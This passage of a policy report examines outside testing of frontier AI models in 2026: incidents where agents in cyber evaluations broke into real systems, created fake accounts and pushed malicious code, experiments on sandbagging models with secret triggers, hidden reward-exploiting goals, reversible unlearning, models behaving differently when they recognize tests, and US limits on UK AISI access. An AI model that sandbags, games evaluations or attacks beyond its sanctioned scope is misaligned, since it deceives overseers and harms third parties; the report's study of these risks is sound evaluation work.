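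Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in nine of its 43 runs, or about 21%, and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, or about 3%. These aren't reliable estimates of how often the models misbehave, because some agents found and reused accounts left by earlier ones, so the runs weren't independent, and the faulty instructions probably contributed to the misbehavior. Still, small tests can easily miss behavior as rare as GPT-5.6 Sol's. If a model misbehaves in one run out of 35, a tester who runs it ten times has about a 75% chance of seeing no misbehavior.

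Irregular, a private evaluator, had similar trouble. In July, it told OpenAI that it had mistakenly connected an exercise to the internet when it had meant to isolate it. The imaginary target shared a name with a real website, and a model broke into the real one. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that in a few cases, unintended internet access led some models to take offensive action in the real world. Anthropic blamed the three incidents it disclosed that month on a mistake in an outside tester's environment.

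These accidents soon led Anthropic to stop outside cyber tests of its unreleased models. Reuters reported that the pause lasted several weeks and that the tests resumed by the end of August with new safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company also briefly paused its own tests of unreleased models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says the company has asked everyone who tests unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of best practices. OpenAI said it would review how it handles requests for lower safeguards and internet access.

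With help from the National Cyber Security Centre, the AI Security Institute (AISI) tightened internet controls and made other changes that allowed it to end its own pause around October 1. In a follow-up that month, AISI (2026) set a stricter rule that its test environments must prevent harm however the model behaves.

The new controls could make some results less accurate. An agent that can't download an unusual tool may fail at an attack that a criminal's agent with full internet access would complete. The institute hopes to keep the tests realistic by allowing some connections and blocking others. It could also copy common tools onto its own network. Future reports should list what an agent could reach, because readers might otherwise take a lower score to mean a safer model.

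The incidents are a better reason to set conditions on access than to refuse it. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during OpenAI's internal testing, so keeping evaluations in-house would not have removed the danger. Before handing over a model with the filters off, a developer can fairly ask an evaluator to isolate its tests and watch them live. Evaluators could ask the same of developers, and UK AISI has started to check part of this. In July 2026 it published early lessons from attacking the software that frontier companies use to monitor their AI agents.

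## Experiments on what limited access hides

Developers have a weaker case for withholding access if it would let a tester find things that testers without it miss than if it would only make the tester surer of the same verdict. Since early 2024, researchers have argued about which of these access does, and a few have run experiments.

### The dispute over black-box audits

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued that auditors learn too little from sending a system questions and reading its answers. They listed five weaknesses. A system accepts so many possible inputs that auditors have to guess which ones matter, and they miss rare failures such as backdoors. Auditors can't study a filter separately from the model behind it. Their results depend on the questions they chose, so a system with biased reasoning can still pass a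 statistical test for discrimination. Explanations based only on outputs are often wrong, and auditors who find a failure learn little about how to fix it.

Cathy O'Neil, whose company audits algorithms, rejected all five points in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on her blog mathbabe. Her audits don't depend on guessed inputs, because she uses all the historical records she can get of how a system treated actual people. She sees an auditor's job as deciding whether something is going wrong, and leaves the cause to engineers. If a system consistently passes a good set of discrimination tests, she doesn't mind what its reasoning looks like. She added that an auditor who was also paid for repairs would have a reason to look for problems that are easy to repair.

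Both sides are right about the systems they have in mind. Suppose a lender's software approved 60% of 10,000 applicants from one group and 50% of 10,000 equally qualified applicants from another. Chance would rarely change that 10-point gap by more than about 1.5 points, so an auditor can be confident the difference is real without seeing any code. O'Neil measures this kind of harm. It happens often, in a known use of the software, and affects people who appear in the records.

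An unreleased frontier model has no such records. A government evaluator wants to know whether the model could help someone make a weapon, and would learn very little about that even from years of ordinary use, because almost no user will ever ask for such help. O'Neil's third answer also depends on a system behaving the same way whether or not someone is testing it. That is a safe assumption for loan software but less safe for a model that can recognize a test.

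*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an audit, partly because it lets the auditor see how the system would actually behave, but leaves open when an auditor needs more. The answer may depend on what the auditor wants to show. Black-box access is enough to show that a model can do something dangerous, but deeper access matters more for showing that it can't. Most of the experiments concern this second case.

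### Four teams and a planted goal

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, gave a model a hidden goal and asked four teams to investigate it. The model had learned to exploit known errors in the program that scored its answers during training. None of the teams knew this. Three teams had the model's weights and its training data, and all three found the goal. The fourth team could only query the model and did not find the goal.

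The result supports Casper and colleagues, but it comes from one failure by one team. That team lacked both the weights and the training data, so the comparison can't show which it needed more. This matters because a developer might agree to share only one of them. Searching the training data doesn't require access to the model's internals.

The exercise also used only models with secret goals, so a team that suspected every model would do well. The same team would do badly in real life, where most models probably have no secret goal. The next experiment included models without one, and the testers did much worse.

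### UK AISI's sandbagging games

Sandbagging is a model's deliberate underperformance on a test. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, set up a contest between two teams of three or four people, led by researchers at UK AISI. The red team prepared five models. Two, Cedar and Oak, underperformed unless they received a secret trigger, which let the red team prove that they still had the hidden ability. The other three were harmless, though two had odd habits meant to arouse suspicion, such as overusing double negatives. The blue team had to work out which models were sandbagging, and on which of five sets of tasks.

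The blue team worked in two phases. In the first, it had 160 person-hours, about a working week for four people. It could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes on the models' activations, but it could not retrain the models. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could retrain the models on up to 16 correct solutions. The team got no feedback between the phases. The table gives the probability the team assigned to each model being a sandbagger.

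| Model | What it really was | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Underperformed on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Underperformed on hacking exercises only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |

In the first phase, the team was right about only one model, Oak. It wrote that Cedar was the only model anyone should deploy. Someone who flipped a coin for each model would do that badly about one time in five. After retraining, the team was right about two. (The probabilities are probably exaggerated, because the rules rewarded confident answers.)

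The score of two out of five understates what retraining achieved. The blue team trained the model repeatedly on one correct solution to a task, then tested it on the rest of the set. This brought out Cedar's full ability, and the team corrected its wrong verdict, which it had held just as confidently. The team ran out of time before it could do the same with the hacking exercises, and it dropped its correct suspicion of Oak. When the researchers retrained Oak this way after the game, its score on those exercises rose by 35 percentage points. A longer test might have caught both sandbaggers with the same access.

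A single example can reveal an ability the model already had because it contains very little information about the other problems. If a model solves far more of them afterwards, it probably could have solved them before. Tic-tac-toe was an exception. The opponent always played the same way, so a model could learn from one winning game how to win every time, and nearly every model's score jumped. The tester has to make sure that the example doesn't give away the answers to the rest of the test.

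Harmless models also improved a little with retraining. Baobab gained 10 points on a set of science questions, and a weaker reference model known to be honest gained 10 points on a set of reasoning tasks, so the blue team couldn't treat every gain as proof of sandbagging. Oak's gain was also misleading. The secret trigger raised its score on the hacking exercises by only 13 points, which suggests that retraining brought out the hidden ability and probably added some more.

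This is a serious problem for catching a sandbagger but a smaller one for measuring danger. A government evaluator mainly needs to know how well a model could perform for someone misusing it, not whether a low score was deliberate. If a model solves 30% of a set of hacking exercises as delivered and 65% after training on one example, the evaluator should plan for 65%. If that figure is a few points too high, the developer would take some unnecessary precautions, but relying on the 30% figure could lead the evaluator to clear a dangerous model.

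The researchers also tried two other kinds of retraining, with less success. Training a model to stop refusing requests didn't raise the sandbaggers' scores. Training on one kind of task and testing on another helped with Cedar, which underperformed broadly, but would not catch a model that underperforms on one subject. So the tester has to retrain the model on the specific ability it is worried about, and needs a correct solution to train on. This method will not reveal a dangerous ability that nobody thought to test for. Governments may be better able to do this retraining than private auditors, because they hold correct answers to some of the most sensitive questions.

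### Why prompts and probes misled the testers

The blue team based most of its first-phase verdicts on prompting. It tried 16 instructions, including some that should have made no difference, such as Bible verses, and looked for surprising jumps in the scores. But the scores of harmless models jumped too, and different models responded to different prompts. Cedar improved less than some of the harmless models. Taylor and colleagues report that the team never found a principled way to tell suspicious gains from innocent ones.

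The team also reached a wrong conclusion from reading transcripts. Yew was a copy of the team's trusted reference model, padded to look bigger. The team expected a bigger model to be more capable and was 95% sure that Yew was sandbagging. A truthful developer could have prevented this mistake by explaining in one sentence where the model came from.

Black-box methods had done better in a practice game with cruder models. By reading transcripts, the team caught one of the two sandbagging models and moderately suspected the other, and it accused none of the harmless models. A government evaluator can reasonably expect to catch clumsy sandbagging without special access. The final game shows only that a determined opponent can defeat these methods.

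Probes were the most promising tool of the first phase. They gave Cedar high deception scores across many tasks, more consistently than they did any other model. But the team couldn't tell whether the probes were detecting deception, so it didn't rely on them. Its caution was understandable, because Baobab's harmless double negatives also set the probes off. Nobody could explain why the probe on Oak failed, though the team's own checks indicated that this result should be ignored.

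Oak's case weakens one of the main hopes for white-box access. Casper and colleagues suggested that a tester could use a model's internals to show that something is absent. In their example, if no classifier can tell from the activations whether a user is liberal or conservative, the model probably isn't flattering users according to their politics. But a classifier can also find nothing because it is a bad one, as the probe on Oak was. A probe that finds nothing is good evidence of absence only if the tester has seen it work on a similar model with a known problem.

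False alarms would matter more to a national evaluator than they did in the game. Suppose 10 of 200 models sandbag, and a method catches 90% of them but also flags 20% of the harmless ones. It will flag 9 sandbaggers and 38 harmless models, so fewer than one in five of the models it flags will be sandbagging. After the events of June 2026, when a government finding helped take two models off the market, developers would have good reason to object to such a test.

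A retraining result is also easier to explain than a probe score. A minister or a company's lawyer can understand that a model solved twice as many problems after being retrained on one example, but they are less likely to act on an unusual pattern in the activations of a middle layer.

### Retraining as a test of removed knowledge

An ability can also stay hidden because the developer tried to remove it and only partly succeeded. Developers sometimes try to remove abilities through "unlearning", training meant to make a model lose particular knowledge, such as how to make a virus more dangerous.

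*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested leading unlearning methods, which are meant to remove harmful abilities, on open models against 11 kinds of attack. Five used only prompts, and six changed the model's activations or weights. Just 16 steps of retraining, each a round of small adjustments to the weights, could undo even the best unlearning methods. That is a tiny amount of work compared with training a model, so the knowledge had mostly survived.

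The researchers also asked whether testers could use retraining to learn about closed models, whose users can only send prompts. They found that the success of some tampering attacks predicted the success of prompt attacks they had held back, though it tended to be a slight overestimate. A tester could therefore use retraining to estimate how well a closed model will resist future jailbreaks. If a model resists every known jailbreak but stops resisting after a few steps of retraining, the developer shouldn't assume that its resistance will last.

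The prediction is only a correlation, and it comes from models much less capable than today's frontier models. A closed model also has filters that retraining doesn't change, so a user might never reach the knowledge the tester uncovered. Still, this is some of the clearest evidence that deeper access can improve forecasts of what ordinary users will be able to do.

Testers can also misread a retrained model. Heavy retraining can remove a model's refusals and damage its abilities at the same time, so that it answers every dangerous question badly. *TamperBench* (2026), a later toolkit for these tests, therefore measures both how harmful the altered model's answers are and how well it still performs on general knowledge. It also standardizes the procedures for attacks and defenses. Researchers had proposed dozens of defenses, which were difficult to compare because different groups had tested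 them in different ways.

### When a model recognizes the test

Repeating a black-box test reduces the effect of chance, but it can't correct for a model that behaves differently when it recognizes the test. Suppose a model takes harmful shortcuts in 10% of real jobs, but recognizes tests 90% of the time and takes no shortcuts when it does. A tester will see harmful shortcuts in only 1% of runs on average, and has a 37% chance of seeing none in 100 runs. Increasing the number of runs to 10,000 would measure that 1% more precisely, but wouldn't bring it closer to the real rate of 10%. Making the test more realistic would help more. If the model recognized the test only half the time, the tester would see harmful shortcuts in 5% of runs.

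Taylor and colleagues note that by 2025 frontier models had most of the abilities needed for sandbagging. The models could show awareness that they were being evaluated, behave differently when they were, and imitate a less capable system on request. This does not mean that they were sandbagging in practice, and the researchers thought that models of the time would probably not get past even basic monitoring. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists four limitations of its analysis of misalignment, one of which is that awareness of being evaluated may be more common than the company believes.

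METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes using AI to review GPT-5's visible reasoning. The review helped METR conclude that the model probably wasn't underperforming on purpose, and it also caught many cases of cheating. A review that found no problems would be less reassuring now, because UK AISI found in December 2026 that visible reasoning had become less dependable.

Deeper access doesn't necessarily reveal why a model behaves well. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examined the runs in which Mythos 5 had acted against real people and organizations, and UK AISI published its own investigation alongside it. Both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). They disagreed about whether newer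 models had behaved better because of better training or because they realized they were being tested. Lack of access alone can't explain the disagreement, since Anthropic can examine its own models in any way it likes. Nobody yet has a dependable way to measure how far a model's good behavior depends on knowing it is being tested.

### What METR learned from withheld information

None of the experiments with planted flaws tested a frontier model. The best evidence about leading closed models comes from METR, which has reviewed several of them in 2026 with access to different amounts of private information. These reviews weren't controlled experiments, but some show what the extra information changed.

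In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed Anthropic's claim that catastrophic risk from its models' misalignment was low as of July. They read the company's internal version of the report but didn't test any models. Examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

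Their best guess was still that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Good monitoring may keep the next model safe too, but the reassurance from limited abilities won't last as models improve.

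Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication. Jurkovic and colleagues say that the company redacted nothing and that they didn't change any conclusions while it was checking the document. That makes the case more convincing, because an outsider criticized a company using information that the company had supplied and could have suppressed.

METR had much more access for its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. It had the private report and extensive other data on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

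The public and private versions of the August report differed in emphasis on how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic publicly described the speedup as considerable but less than twofold. In the private version, the company's central estimate was just under two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement may well have been accurate, but a reader would not have guessed from it how close the estimate was to two.

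Deeper access gave METR a better-informed opinion in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but readers have to take that opinion largely on trust. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to keep it from competitors. Both METR and Anthropic's researchers were also unsure how to interpret much of that evidence.

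Extra information can also make a tester less worried. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report, it found that a survey of the company's staff was too small to show much and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed that the risk from automated research was very low. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. Only some of the evidence METR used was private, so the case is stronger support for gathering several kinds of evidence than for access in particular.

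METR's tests before releases show why evaluators increasingly need information from developers. In June, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had tested could solve, and METR could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. It judged the model to be roughly in line with earlier trends, and a little extra information from Anthropic supported this. When METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.1 in September, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR also ran a few tests of its own over ten business days.

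This approach lets a small team assess a model it can no longer measure with its own tests, but it makes the team depend on the developer's honesty and competence. An evaluator could reduce that dependence by trying to reproduce a few of the 212 results, chosen at random.

Developers can make mistakes about their own models, and an outsider's request may reveal them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found the three break-ins it disclosed in July. In August, while gathering transcripts requested by METR, it noticed a set that the search had missed and found a fourth case there. This prompted it to search roughly 481 million transcripts, and it found no others of similar severity, which gave better grounds for reassurance than the first search had.

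Similarly, *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, investigating OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, made major findings only after OpenAI supplied more complete data. The first batch contained over a thousand long transcripts, so an investigator who stopped there might not have known that anything was missing.

### Which gains are best supported

The planted flaws could be easier or harder to find than natural ones. Taylor and colleagues trained their models directly to underperform, so these models leave fewer traces than one that has to reason its way to sandbagging. That would make the game harder than real life. But a model that underperforms until it receives a trigger may be easier to retrain than one that has its own goals and resists retraining. Both sandbaggers came from the same open-weight model, Llama 3.3 70B, which was far behind the frontier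 by late 2026, and only one blue team played. The game can therefore show that a method sometimes works or fails, but not how often.

Subject to those limits, retraining on examples of the tested task has the best experimental support. It brought out the hidden ability in both of UK AISI's sandbagging models, and in a separate study retraining recovered knowledge that developers had tried to remove. Testers can retrain a model through a controlled interface, so the developer doesn't have to hand over the weights. The main drawback is for the evaluator, which would have to put a correct solution to a dangerous problem on the developer's computers or find a secure way to avoid doing so.

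Information from the developer comes next. The evidence for its value is less controlled, but it comes from real frontier models, and in METR's reviews the information changed specific judgments about monitoring and the pace of research. It also takes little effort to provide. Neither of METR's reviews of the August report overturned the conclusion that risk was low, so limited access does not always hide a serious danger. But the reviews did change the reason for thinking the risk was low, and how long that reason could be expected to hold.

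The case for letting evaluators read a model's activations is, for now, weaker than the case for letting them retrain it. Probes identified one sandbagging model that every black-box method had missed, but they also reacted to harmless behaviors and failed on the other sandbagging model. An evaluator could use probes to decide where to investigate further, but shouldn't clear a model because a probe found nothing. A developer that refuses access to activations is withholding less than one that refuses retraining.

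The missing experiment would vary access to a real frontier model and keep everything else the same. A government evaluator could run a simple version during its normal work by testing a new model through the ordinary interface and writing down its conclusions before retraining the model or looking at the developer's internal results. UK AISI's game used this order, and adopting it would add little to the cost of a test. After about ten models, the evaluator would know how often the later stages had changed its conclusions, and it could show developers that record when asking for more access.

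## How one government can limit another's testing

A developer that wants to give a foreign evaluator more access may not be free to do so. In 2026 the US government twice intervened between American developers and foreign testers. In June it used a legal order that covered all foreigners. In September it asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until American officials had tested them.

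### The June export directive

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, and only selected organizations could use it. In the weeks before the launch, UK AISI, the US government, several private groups and Anthropic's own staff tried to break Fable's safeguards. They spent thousands of hours in total and found no universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

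On the evening of June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to cut off every foreign national's access to both models. The order covered foreigners living in the US, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone.

Anthropic said the letter didn't explain the security concern in detail. The company believed officials had learned of a narrow way around Fable's safeguards, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It said other public models could find the same flaws. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, draws on press reports that describe a more serious problem. According to those reports, an American company warned officials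 that researchers had got past the safeguards to abilities such as finding unknown software flaws and writing working attacks. The public evidence doesn't show which account is more accurate.

The department restored access in stages. On June 26 it exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5. Quartz reported roughly 100 approved organizations, all of them American according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). On June 30 the department withdrew the remaining controls. In return, Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look for security risks and deal with them proactively, according to a letter seen by Reuters and reported by DW.

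These 18 days affected testers as well as customers. UK AISI's researchers in London are foreign nationals, so Anthropic would have needed a license to let the institute use either model. The practical loss was probably small, because UK AISI had already tested Fable's safeguards and was running Mythos 5 again by late July. If the letter had arrived three weeks earlier, it would have stopped a British pre-release test.

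### Approval of the first users

While the controls on Anthropic were still in force, the White House asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" ability. OpenAI publicly confirmed the request, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a staff memo obtained by The Information that the government was approving access "customer by customer". Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* adds that AI companies were confused about which agency was in charge.

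In mid-July, CNBC reported that the government would also approve the lists of partners that get early access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's most capable models. The approvals would go through Gold Eagle, a new White House clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. A White House official denied this, saying that decisions on releases "rest entirely with the companies". The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* sides with CNBC's unnamed sources, citing what had just happened to Anthropic and OpenAI. Those events make the report plausible but don't confirm it. It is also unclear whether the approvals would apply to foreign government testers or only to companies using the models to defend their networks.

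### Mythos 5.1 and the September request

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on September 1 without giving it to UK AISI first. The Financial Times described this as the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Comparable American organizations did get access, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) records that METR tested the model. Anthropic had announced that Mythos 5.1 was available only to some US organizations and that the company was working with the government to add international partners, but it did not explain why those partners couldn't include UK AISI.

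By contrast, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated September 3 of that same week, includes sections on UK AISI's tests of the model's alignment and of how easily its behavior can be monitored. The British government cited these tests in its reply to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (2026) and avoided criticizing Anthropic. In private, officials were more worried. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) describes British fears that only the US government would get to review frontier models.

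On September 24, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from UK AISI until the US had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Neither company would comment. Two days before Politico's story, Anthropic had launched Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly treated this as Anthropic's second refusal in a month, but the companies hadn't confirmed whether UK AISI had seen those models.

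The hold seems to have ended in October. The Telegraph reported on October 11 that the administration had reversed its decision after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, says the reversal restored the institute's access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The White House and the companies did not immediately respond to Reuters (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026).

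The reported length of the interruption, 17 days, is the time between Politico's story and The Telegraph's. The interruption may have been longer, since Mythos 5.1 came out more than three weeks before Politico's story. Butcher writes that a White House order led Anthropic to restrict that model. This may be right, but Anthropic hasn't confirmed it, and the other accounts describe a request rather than an order.

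### Which measures were law

| Action | Public evidence | Force |
|---|---|---|
| June export directive | Anthropic's statement and the commerce secretary's letters | Legal order, on disputed authority |
| Limited release of GPT-5.6 | OpenAI's announcement | Request |
| Approval of partner lists | CNBC's unnamed sources, with a White House denial | Unclear |
| Mythos 5.1 kept from UK AISI | Financial Times report; the institute's director acknowledged the lack of access | Company's decision, for unknown reasons |
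| Hold on new models for UK AISI | Politico report, which a British official confirmed | Request |
| End of the hold | Telegraph report | Request withdrawn |

Export controls are normally published rules, so a company can check in advance whether it needs a license. The Commerce Department instead used an "is-informed" letter, a notice to a single company that it needs a license for particular exports. The department relied partly on a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the letter the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons.

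Export law also covers "deemed exports". If an American company shows controlled technology to a British employee in its San Francisco office, the law treats this as an export to Britain. That is why the letter covered Anthropic's own staff, and why the department mentioned deemed exports when it withdrew the controls on June 30, as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports.

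The department's most contested step was to treat using a model over the internet as an export. Mayer Brown cites official opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software isn't an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power. The letter's other legal basis was a rule about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, but the department applied it to all foreigners, including citizens of allied countries. Legion, a legal AI startup whose developers in Canada had lost access, sued on June 23, according to SC Media UK. Because the department lifted the controls a week later, the courts may never decide the question.

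When foreign evaluators test a model through an interface, the weights stay on the developer's computers. But if sending a prompt from London counts as an export, even the most limited black-box test needs a license.

The Office of the National Cyber Director asked both companies for the September hold, and no report cites a law that required them to agree. But the request put pressure on them, because both had recently seen what the government could do. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes the June directive as a reminder that the government can also order companies to provide what they offer voluntarily.

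Classification law could prevent American testers from telling UK AISI what they found, but it protects the government's information and doesn't normally stop a company from showing its own model to others. Because the NSA's standard for early review is classified, a foreign institute can't work out in advance which models the US will want to see first.

No public information suggests that CAISI's agreements with developers forbid foreign testing, but the government can also influence developers as a large customer. According to Chatham House, a directive of June 5 told agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology. The Defense Department had already labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", the first time it had done this to an American company. A company that risks losing government business has commercial reasons to grant a request that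 it could legally refuse.

### The arguments in Washington and London

The American case is that a model with unusual hacking ability endangers American networks as soon as outsiders can use it. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reports that a senior official told Politico the government wants to learn what a model can do, and secure its own systems, before companies share it with partners. The official also said that the US reviews the models first "because they're American companies". UK AISI's accident in July, when agents in one of its tests acted against real people, gives the case some support, although the official didn't cite it.

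The argument is stronger for Mythos 5.1 than for models on general sale. Anthropic limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted users, so each additional team with access added some risk. Opus 5.5 was a general release. Withholding such a model from British testers in the weeks before launch does little for American security if British customers, including any criminals among them, can use it soon afterwards.

Reviewing a model in the US first also doesn't have to exclude Britain. The official said that US-first review had been American policy for every new frontier model, yet UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. If the policy was already in force, it must have concerned the order of testing. But the order matters when time is short. If a developer finishes a model 20 days before launch and American testers need 15 days, British testers get five. Testing at the same time would give both countries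 all 20.

Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, sees a broader motive. According to The Next Web, he argued that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. If so, a British-led network of institutes with early access to American models could look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. That seems exaggerated, since UK AISI has no power to block a release, but some American officials may see it that way.

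Britain's main argument is that a second tester finds things the first one misses. Suppose CAISI and UK AISI would each find a flaw 60% of the time. If their results are independent, both will miss it 16% of the time, compared with 40% for CAISI alone. The real gain is smaller because the two bodies use similar methods, but UK AISI has more staff and money than CAISI. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, made a similar point when he called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent".

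If Washington limited UK AISI's testing of OpenAI's models, it would lose findings that help American companies. In 29.2% of the institute's simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out supply-chain attacks, creating fake identities and pushing malicious code into imitation open-source projects (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). The institute knew what to look for because it had seen an attack of this kind aimed at real people in July. The finding is as useful to an American company using GPT-6 Astra as it is to a British one.

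Britain also has its own users to protect. After UK AISI found that GPT-6.2 Astra could break into its hardest practice network, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organizations to reassess their defenses immediately. An American test could have supported the same advice only if the US had shared the result. Chatham House argues that shutting out foreign institutes weakens the evidence all countries need in a shared emergency and does not make the US better prepared.

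### The companies in between

Anthropic obeyed the June directive and criticized it the same day. It said a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that applying that standard across the industry would halt new releases. But it also said governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Altman criticized the GPT-5.6 restrictions more mildly, telling staff they were "not our preferred long term model".

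Both companies said much less about Britain. Agreeing to the September request meant minor embarrassment with an ally, while refusing it risked another fight with a government that had recently taken Anthropic's best models off the market. RUSI argues that without a common standard for access, each company has to negotiate with Washington alone, and that a shared standard would make the pressure easier to resist. It also notes that in 2025 Microsoft promised European customers that it would go to court if any government ordered it to suspend its services there. A developer could make a similar promise to foreign testers, though it would help more against a formal order than a quiet request, because a company can't sue over a request it has accepted.

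### What UK AISI missed

The clearest loss was the chance to test Mythos 5.1 before release. The system card describes it and Fable 5.1 as having the strongest overall hacking ability of any models Anthropic had released. Fable 5.1 is the same model with more safeguards, and it was on sale to the public from September 1. The institute could presumably have tested it as a customer, but only with the filters on and too late to influence the launch. Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5.1. British testers would have been well placed to check that claim because they had spent the spring trying to break the safeguards on its predecessor.

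Losing access can also interrupt a longer collaboration. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic said in 2025 it had given government researchers systems at several stages of development, along with early safeguards and internal security information. Testers who join after launch have less time to learn information they would otherwise have had for weeks.

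It isn't clear how fully access has returned. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9. METR contributed a report on Mythos 5.2's abilities to the system card (Mowshowitz, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 2026), but it is uncertain whether UK AISI tested the model before release. Anthropic also announced that it had expanded the programs through which organizations can apply to use Mythos for security or biomedical work (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). An institute that gets access through these programs would still be testing the model after its release.

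There is better evidence of cooperation on GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out on November 17, and UK AISI published its test results two weeks later. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a test on Zero Energy, a practice company network that security specialists had reviewed and that had no deliberately built way in. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the model succeeded in all 12 attempts. The model's cyber safeguards were off, which requires the developer's help, so AISI had more access than a customer would. The publication date doesn't show whether AISI had that access before the launch. If it didn't, its warning to British organizations came two weeks later than it could have.

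### Allies with less access

Other allies had less access to begin with. According to Chatham House, Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, but the export directive took it away within days. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, began testing Mythos 5 in September, about three months after the model's release, but did not have Mythos 5.1. Britain had tested Fable 5's safeguards before launch, so the EU was well behind on this family of models.

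ENISA is separate from the AI Office, which can legally demand access but is not publicly known to have tested any of these models. RUSI says developers are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator. An American export order could also conflict with an AI Office demand. If the AI Office demanded the model behind Fable and the Commerce Department refused a license, Anthropic would have to break either EU or American law. It might instead withdraw the model from Europe, leaving customers without the product and the regulator still unable to test it. EU law can't make an American export legal, although the EU has more leverage than Britain because its market is larger.

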